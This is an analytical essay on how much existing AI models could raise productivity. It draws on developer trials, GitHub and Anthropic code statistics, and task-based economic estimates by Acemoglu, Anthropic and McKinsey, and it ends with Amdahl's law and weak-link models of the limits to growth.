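O'Neill described forgetting as a problem for models that learn separately for each employer. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep training new ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton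 has a stake in this, having co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. A cure would also have to work at the scale of a frontier model, with different updates for thousands of firms.

The clearest measured gain from better memory is still Astra's improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which came from the scaffold rather than new weights. But each game is short, so the result doesn't show whether Astra would be better at a job after six months than on its first day.

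Patel's own podcast offers a small example of what has changed. In a sponsor's message accompanying Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he describes how his team uses an agent called Grok Bot. When his editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and finds the exact moments that Patel's notes refer to. The praise means little because it is an advertisement, but the division of labour is much as he predicted in 2025, in that AI does a useful subtask and he still has an editor.

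In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel complained that AI companies were throwing away their most valuable data. He repeated in August 2026 that he didn't think AI could do whole jobs as well as people if it carried only text files from one session to the next. He also extended the saxophone analogy to an endless line of students, saying that none of them would ever play well on the first try even if each added to the notes.

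In November, Patel (2026) shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics convinced him that models would soon automate AI research, and that this would compress many years of progress into one.

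His view of existing models stayed the same. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. It can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". His new forecast depends on models that nobody has built yet, so it would not come true if progress halted today.

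## What software development shows about deep integration

Firms have integrated AI more deeply into programming than into any other occupation, so programming is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that existing models could transform work. Patel still employs a video editor, but Amodei told him on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code.

### Why programming came first

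Programmers happen to organise their work in a way that suits agents. The code records much of what a newcomer needs to know, and automatic tests can show within minutes whether a change has broken something. Most of the tools accept typed commands, so an agent doesn't have to click through menus. Programmers also save their work in small, reversible steps called commits, which makes many mistakes easy to fix.

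Programmers also had a procedure for checking each other's work long before AI. A programmer groups some commits into a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before merging it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) explains that on GitHub, a website where developers keep and share code, they can assign a problem to an agent just as they would to a colleague. An insurer that wanted to assign and review claims work this way would usually have to build the system first.

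Developers could also start using AI tools without a big company project. But integration is far from complete even in software. Amodei called Claude Code extremely easy to set up, though he said large enterprises adopt it many months later than start-ups.

### METR's two trials

The first AI coding tools only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials of such a tool among 4,867 developers at three companies and reports a productivity gain of 26 percent. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6 and 46 percent.

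METR got a very different result with the more capable tools of early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and it decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that the developers forecast AI would make them 24 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

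The tools have changed so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result is clearly different from zero.

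By then the method had largely stopped working, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. A trial that excludes such tasks could miss most of the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It is now considering shorter, more intensive trials and trials with fixed tasks.

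*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found an average speed-up of 6 percent, rising to 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they held back from the experiment would probably have raised the average. The reanalysis can't show by how much, because nobody timed them.

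The developers' reluctance does not prove that AI makes them much faster, because the participants in the first trial liked AI too, and it was slowing them down. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial covered different people, but the discrepancy is still a reason to discount the survey's figures. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

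### From lines of code to software people use

Demirer and colleagues have the best evidence on what happens after someone writes the code. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to start a busy project, so the researchers also matched them on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks reduce the bias from this timing but can't rule it out.

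The effects were very large at the start of the process and much smaller at the end:

| What developers produced | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

MIT Sloan notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, so the 1.3 in the last row reflects only the two earlier generations. The agents that work alongside a developer are a fairer example. They increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

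Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and judge whether the product is ready, and more code doesn't make up for too little of that work. Farrag cites data on over 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98 percent and review time by 91 percent, but the firms delivered software no faster.

Still, 30 percent more releases from the same developers is a big gain by ordinary standards. If their hours stayed the same, it would equal more than 11 years of productivity growth at the postwar American rate of 2.3 percent. Valuable work can also hardly show up in a count of releases. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

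Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and little on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from another. The data exclude software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

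The quality of code is harder to measure than the quantity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that agents sped up projects only where developers had not used AI before, while in all projects the code became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings. That was in January, and the models have improved since. By May, many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was about as good as their colleagues', though some disagreed. Anthropic also has Claude review proposed code changes, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

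Coding agents can now complete many pull requests alone. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports that no person intervened in 58 percent of the pull requests made by GitHub's agent, although these were typically narrower than the rest. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which covers 9,428 pull requests by five agents, most of the work was repetitive and well structured. However, in the code of OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. But AI models made those time estimates, and few programmers are as good at using agents as the people who build them.

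### Anthropic's figures

Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes depend on what one counts. The company stated in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026. As Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code people had to correct. When Amodei said earlier that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share nearer 50 percent for code that engineers had merged, and closer to 90 percent only if one also counted code such as single-use scripts.

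The filing also put average daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. Engineers may have increased their output more than fivefold in three months, but it seems at least as likely that the two figures measure somewhat different things. The earlier figure counted lines merged by the typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents can raise. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

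Amodei gave a far smaller number in February 2026, when he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. He also told Patel that writing 90 percent of the lines of code is "a very weak criterion". Doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks would mean more, because those also include setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.

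Kwa estimated how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, they become about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of their work. But AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. They may also produce a lot of code of little value, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on a productivity gain of about 2.5 times, and added that some colleagues disagree.

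His method works much less well for the newer figure. Putting 45 into the same equations gives answers from 3.7 to 12 times, depending on how well code can substitute for other work.

Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI research by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Using a rough formula from Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that research would go about 1.8 times as fast. That is much more than Amodei's 15 to 20 percent speed-up, but Amodei was speaking several months earlier, before the largest increases in code.

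Later statements also suggest that writing code is only part of the job. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that Claude was doing 26 percent of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from almost none in February. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November the company called a drastic acceleration of progress "imminent". The acceleration had presumably not happened yet, although Claude was already writing nearly all the code.

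Anthropic's financial results aren't a good measure of what its engineers achieved, because a company short of chips can't serve every customer, however good its code is, and the code that engineers write this quarter may go into a model that it sells next year. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after spending about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as in the same months of 2025.

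### Whether better models or better integration drove the gains

In software, the gains mostly came in jumps when better models arrived, as one would expect if limited model ability was the main obstacle. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools tracked the release dates of major models. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff had access to a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers were already keen users of AI, so a sudden willingness to adopt it is unlikely to explain that jump. But better tools often came out together with better models, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

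The later stages are different because firms could improve them without a new model. They could automate more of their tests, let agents approve low-risk changes and give developers more authority to release software. If models stopped improving, much of the remaining gain in software would probably come from this kind of reorganisation. But reviewers are slow partly because agents make mistakes that the tests miss, and reorganisation can't fix that.

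Anthropic is more optimistic. It expects major changes even if capabilities were frozen, and writes that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, which would make each employee ten times as productive. Its own researchers' median estimate in March 2026 was about four times, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high, and the gain in releases on GitHub is much smaller. A few small firms may achieve a tenfold gain, but the software industry as a whole is far from it.

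Anthropic's best example shows the same difficulty. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks, but people could not patch them as fast as it found them.

### Demand for developers

When developers become more productive, firms can employ fewer of them or produce more software. If each developer releases 1.3 times as much software, a firm needs only 77 percent as many developers to produce the same amount as before, but it needs all of them to produce 30 percent more.

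The app marketplaces suggest that consumers don't want much more software, or at least haven't found it yet. There seems to be more unmet demand inside companies. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and making long-postponed repairs. Developers are also writing more code. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. But commits take little effort to make, so a 14-fold rise doesn't mean that firms want 14 times as much software.

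Amodei expects demand for software engineers eventually to fall by 90 percent, but well after AI starts writing all the code. He said that even when AI can do all of today's engineering tasks, engineers could move on to managing higher-level work. Anthropic's filing describes the beginning of that change, with engineers increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work. This fits the GitHub evidence, since a firm whose developers spend nearly twice as long on reviews can't easily dismiss its reviewers, though it may need fewer people whose main job is to write straightforward code.

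### Law, finance, administration and care

Outside programming, most people still use AI by chatting with it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations. Employees used it for tasks including writing, legal and regulatory work, and finance, and the amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but agents accounted for very little of that text. Companies spend an average of less than $75 a month on each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Code users, by contrast, use it for an average of 20 hours a week.

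Slow diffusion surely explains some of this gap. Programmers also began with simpler tools, and when they added agents, the gain in commits rose from 40 to 140 percent. Lawyers and accountants could make a similar move with existing models. Whether they would benefit as much depends largely on how they can check the results.

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compares agents with chatbots at writing code for economic statistics. Agents eliminated nearly all the failures in which the code didn't run or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong number. An agent can see that a program has crashed but may not notice a wrong number that looks normal.

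Few mistakes in legal work are as obvious as a software crash. A badly drafted clause looks much like a good one, and the firm may learn of the mistake only when somebody sues years later. Lawyers have plenty of written material, so agents could help them a lot with research and first drafts, but someone qualified would have to read the result closely. Courts also won't issue more judgments just because lawyers produce more drafts, if the number of judges stays the same.

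Finance is more mixed. An agent matching payments to invoices has something like an automatic test, because the totals have to agree. There is no such check when it values a company, and even the eventual share price won't show whether the reasoning was sound.

Care work is the least like programming. A model can draft a nurse's notes or arrange a rota, but it can't wash a patient or notice by touch that someone has a fever. If a nurse spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on records and AI halves that time, the hospital gains a useful hour of care per shift without automating the nurse's job.

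Routine administration may be the work most similar to programming. Offices that handle permits, claims or invoices have thousands of similar cases and could build tests from their records of past decisions. They would still have to deal with old software and access rights, which programmers mostly avoided. But an office's work on a claim is done once the claim is correctly settled, while a developer's code still has to pass through review, release and a crowded market. Faster agents would not bring in more claims, though, so the savings would mainly be in staff hours.

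## How much output current models could add if used everywhere

To get from savings in one office to the output of a whole economy, economists divide all paid work into tasks, estimate what AI saves on each and add up the savings. The calculation has three inputs:

*gain in total factor productivity = share of work AI affects × share of that work where using it pays × average cost saving*

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem. If handling invoices accounts for 2 percent of all costs in the economy and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources. As long as the savings are small, adding them up across tasks gives a good estimate of the total.

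The gain is a one-time increase in the level of output. Economists often divide it by ten and quote it as extra growth per year, which assumes that adoption takes ten years. If models never improved, growth would return to its old rate once everyone was using them.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used these inputs:

- AI affects 19.9 percent of work. This is based on a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues, in which people and GPT-4 read short task descriptions and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed.
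- Using AI pays in 23 percent of that work within ten years.
- AI cuts costs there by 14.4 percent. Early experiments with call-centre staff and with writing tasks found an average labour saving of 27 percent, and labour is only a little over half of total costs.

Multiplying the three gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, which *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) presents as an upper limit. The first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), had 0.71 percent. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success for a model to learn from.

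The 23 percent is the least reliable input. It comes from an MIT study of computer vision, which estimated when a firm would save money by building a system that inspects things by camera. A firm that wants help with letters can buy a subscription to a language model instead of building a system. But an agent that pays invoices needs engineers, test systems and access rights, so its costs may be closer to those of the vision systems.

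Full integration means firms have already made these investments, so the share becomes 100 percent. That is too high, since some procedures are too rare to repay the cost of automating them. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes them one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Change | Work affected | Share where use pays | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
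| None | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Use pays everywhere | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI affects twice as much work | 40% | 100% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| AI saves 50% of labour time | 40% | 100% | 26.7% | 10.7% |
| AI saves 80% of labour time | 40% | 100% | 42.7% | 17.1% |

The 40 percent is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which used Acemoglu's framework but found almost twice as much labour income exposed to AI as Acemoglu did. The 50 percent saving is only an illustration, and the 80 percent is Claude's estimate, discussed below.

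Full integration more than quadruples the estimated gain, while the largest time saving triples it and the higher exposure estimate doubles it. A good deal of Acemoglu's pessimism is therefore about whether using AI will be profitable, which the thought experiment sets aside. But full integration alone yields a gain of only 2.9 percent. The gain would be much larger only if the models saved much more time per task or could help with much more of the work.

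*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) redoes Acemoglu's calculation with experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, but it uses the increase in output per hour where the calculation needs the time saved. It multiplies 19.9 percent by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for each task, and using that figure instead gives about 7 percent. The 175.1 percent is also a projection from the trend in model size, so even the lower estimate doesn't describe existing models.

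### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated how much then-current models would add if everybody used them. It had Claude review 100,000 conversations from its chat service and judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with Claude's help. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about an hour and a half on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

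Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, and weighted the savings by pay. It assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of total factor productivity growth. Software developers accounted for 19 percent of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contributed very little.

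Over the decade, this gain in total factor productivity is roughly 16 times Acemoglu's. Most of the difference comes from the saving per task, which is six times as large in Anthropic's estimate. The rest, a factor of about 2.5, comes from the share of work on which people would use AI. Measured by pay, Anthropic's total implies a share of only about 11 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's estimate.

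Part of that factor comes from the choice of formula. Suppose staff spend a tenth of their time on reports and AI cuts the time to write each one by 80 percent. If the firm wants the same number of reports, it saves 8 percent of its hours. Anthropic instead uses the logarithm of the speed-up, which gives a gain of about 16 percent. That is correct if the staff keep spending a tenth of their time on reports, write five times as many, and the firm has a good use for the extra reports.

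The 80 percent figure is also uncertain because Claude was judging its own usefulness. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as the developers did (its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' forecasts), but it tended to overestimate how long they took. Anthropic had no recorded times for work outside software. Users also probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most.

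The most important omission is what happens after the chat ends. Claude can't see how long the user spends checking a contract or rewriting a memo, which can be considerable even for people who are very good at using AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce.

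In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and tried to account for failures by multiplying each time saving by the task's success rate. This lowered the annual gain from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for use through the API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. When Anthropic also assumed that slow tasks hold back the rest of a job, the gains fell to 0.8 and 0.6 points.

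Anthropic's adjustment for failures is probably too small. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI, and the AI succeeds two times out of three. The adjustment reduces the saving from 48 minutes to 32. But a failed attempt also wastes the 12 minutes, so the average saving is 28 minutes. If someone then needs ten minutes to check each result, the saving falls to 18 minutes, which is 30 percent of the hour instead of the original 80 percent.

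Controlled trials have found similar results. Anthropic lists trials with savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one in which AI made people slower. Korinek and colleagues, relying on field trials and data from leading firms, assume a gain per task in 2026 equivalent to saving 26 to 36 percent of the time. On their logarithmic scale, this is about a quarter of the gain estimated from Claude conversations.

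People who use AI at work disagree about the savings too. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 59 percent of Anthropic's staff thought a suitable task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff have better tools and more practice, so some of this difference could disappear with better integration. But they also do a lot of programming, where work is easy to check. METR's first trial is also a reason not to trust anyone's impression of the time saved.

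### Hours that machines could take over

Other estimates measure how much work AI could do, but not the effect on output. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) is one such study, done for the consulting firm McKinsey. According to the McKinsey Global Institute, existing technologies could "in theory" automate activities that take up about 57 percent of American work hours. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* attributes 44 percentage points of this to AI agents and 13 to robots, provided companies redesign their work around them.

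In its research on automation, McKinsey divides jobs into activities and judges whether technology has the abilities each activity requires. This measures technical potential. It leaves out the cost of building the systems, the time people would spend checking them, and the question of who pays when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Many activities also depend on each other. An agent may be able to draft a budget and schedule a meeting, but several managers still have to agree on what to cut.

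If agents could take over 44 percent of work hours at little cost, moving those hours into the remaining work would raise output by almost 80 percent, provided workers had enough equipment. That is far more than Acemoglu or Anthropic calculated for existing models, which is a reason to doubt that McKinsey's 44 percent measures what firms could actually save.

MIT's Iceberg Index, also from late 2025, gives a much lower estimate. Researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and compared their capabilities with the skills each occupation requires. The tools' capabilities overlapped with skills worth 11.7 percent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The index mainly covers cognitive work, and it measures whether tools and workers have skills in common, not whether an employer would accept the tools' results. Like McKinsey's figure, it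 does not account for checking, coordination or liability.

The two studies appeared within weeks of each other and covered the same workforce. Even without the robots, McKinsey's figure is nearly four times the other study's. One measures hours and the other wages, but that can't explain much of the difference. The main reason is probably that there is no agreed way to tell from a task's description whether AI can do it.

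### What AI could do and what people use it for

In March 2026, Anthropic compared one such measure of ability with records of actual use. It measured ability with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which score a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. It measured use by counting the tasks for which people regularly used Claude at work, with full weight for tasks they had automated and half weight for tasks where Claude only assisted them.

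The theoretical measure far exceeded observed use. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical measure covered 94 percent of tasks and observed use covered 33 percent. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work was 90 percent. Observed use was highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives, and was 67 percent for data entry clerks. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, were in jobs with no measurable use.

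Counting tasks can also misrepresent how much of a job AI can do, because some tasks take much more time than others. Anthropic's January report found that Claude covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one was entering data, which takes up most of their day. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes up most of their time.

Optimists read the gap as unused ability. Anthropic says legal constraints, missing software connections and required human checks may be why people don't yet use AI for some tasks it could speed up. The survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading better. It found that people use AI in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. If AI helps one accountant with a task, it could presumably help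 many of the accountants who do the same task without it.

The theoretical measure may instead overstate what models can do. The raters saw a short description of each task, not the files, exceptions and people involved in doing it. One task with the top score is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. A model can easily write the message, but someone has to know whether the patient should still be taking the drug, and a doctor is liable if the answer is wrong. Anthropic never observed Claude doing this task. The score also reflects whether AI can speed up a task, which is much less than doing it alone, so a score of 94 percent for programmers does not mean that AI could replace 94 percent of their work.

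Observed AI use in computer occupations was only about a third of the theoretical level, even though firms have integrated AI most deeply there. If slow adoption were the only cause, the gap should have been much smaller.

Neither measure is reliable enough to settle the matter. The theoretical ratings date from early 2023, before agents worked well, so they may miss tasks that current models can do. The measure of observed use leaves out everything people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. It may also overstate use in some jobs, because Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. A chat about editing one lawyer's letter can then be counted as evidence of AI use for editing in dozens of other jobs.

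### Larger than the internet, or about the same

The observed measure is a cautious starting point for this estimate. Averaged over all jobs, it covers 14 percent of work, the figure Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026. If people always used AI for that work and saved as much time as in trials, total factor productivity would rise by 2.5 to 3.8 percent. Acemoglu's inputs, which he derived differently, gave 2.9 percent with full integration.

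A rough calculation with the equations of Korinek and colleagues, including the extra investment in computers, gives a rise in GDP of about 6 percent under the assumptions of their modest scenario and 10 percent under those of their substantial one.

Whether a gain of 6 to 10 percent exceeds the internet's effect depends on which estimate of that effect one uses. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the internet to its modest scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 1.6 percent by 2030. By that standard, 6 to 10 percent is clearly larger, even if it takes ten years. But according to Anthropic's January report, an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would bring back the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when firms were adopting computers and the internet. Spread over ten years, 6 to 10 percent adds a little less than that each year. So on cautious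 inputs, existing models would have an effect about as large as the internet's, and quite possibly larger.

The true figure is probably higher. The 14 percent is based on data from late 2025, and models have become much stronger since. If today's models could usefully affect 30 percent of work with the same savings per task, the productivity gain would be 5 to 8 percent. The formula also counts only savings on work people already do, so it leaves out new products, faster research and new ways of organising a business.

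On these numbers, current models are much further from the threshold of automating most office employment. In management, professional, sales and office jobs, observed use covers 22 percent of the work, and much of that is assistance to someone who still does the job. McKinsey's estimate that agents could do 44 percent of all work hours would change this conclusion if nearly all of those hours were in office jobs. These jobs make up about 62 percent of American employment, so agents could then do about 70 percent of office work. Whether current models meet this threshold therefore depends heavily on whether activities that are automatable "in theory" could also be automated in a real office.

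Even very generous inputs don't produce growth on the scale of an industrial revolution. The highest figure in the table, 17.1 percent over ten years, would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, it would then grow 2.6 times as fast, just short of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's mild definition of transformative AI. If McKinsey's 44 percent of hours led to an 80 percent rise in output over a decade, the American economy would grow by about 8 percent a year, less than half the rate that Cotra's definition requires.

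## How the work AI cannot do limits the gain

The formula in the last section adds up the savings from each task as if the tasks were independent. That works well enough while the savings are small. But if AI did most of a job, the output would depend more and more on the part it couldn't do. For example, a lawyer who gets first drafts instantly can still take on only as many clients as she has time to meet.

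### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to calculate this limit comes from computing. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can share. The law named after him is

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose an analyst's projects each take 20 hours of research and 20 hours of meetings, and AI makes the research ten times faster. A project now takes 22 hours instead of 40, so she completes 1.8 times as many. Even if the research took no time at all, the meetings would still take 20 hours, so she could never do more than twice as many.

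| Share of work accelerated | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Once AI does half the work ten times faster, making it even faster hardly helps, but having it do more of the work helps a lot. This matters if AI progress halts, because better chips would keep making existing models faster without giving them new abilities.

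The law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work and that the analyst can use the time she saves for more meetings. She gains more if she can replace some meetings with extra research. If her clients have no time for more meetings, she works shorter days but completes no extra projects.

### Weak links

Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how flexible the mix of work is. If one kind of work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, the mix is fixed, like four wheels to a car. When σ is below one, tasks are complements, and a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of total spending, whereas its share grows when σ is above one.

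A standard formula for total output *Y*, where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and *αᵢ* is its weight, is

*Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

Suppose two tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Doing ten times as much of one task and the same amount of the other raises output to 1.8 times its original level. Output cannot exceed twice that level, however much more of the first task is done. These figures match the analyst's numbers. With an elasticity of 0.9, the limit would be 512 times the original level.

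In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this formula with an elasticity of 0.3. They call tasks "weak links" because every task is essential, so output is limited by the remaining tasks even if some can be done in unlimited amounts. Within each task, they assume machines and people are perfect substitutes and firms use whichever is cheaper.

They then imagine AI doing all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, in unlimited quantity. Their formula for the resulting output is (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ)). The formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out what displaced office workers would produce in other jobs. The last column below is a rough calculation with the same equation, assuming these workers all move to the remaining jobs and are as productive as the people already there.

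| Elasticity | GDP if other tasks' output is fixed | GDP if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

Even the smallest of these gains is probably larger than the gain from the internet. But current models provide far less than unlimited free office work, and even that wouldn't produce anything like explosive growth at the low elasticities.

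Evidence from computers offers some support for a low elasticity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide what to calculate. As an elasticity below one would predict, computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as they became vastly more powerful.

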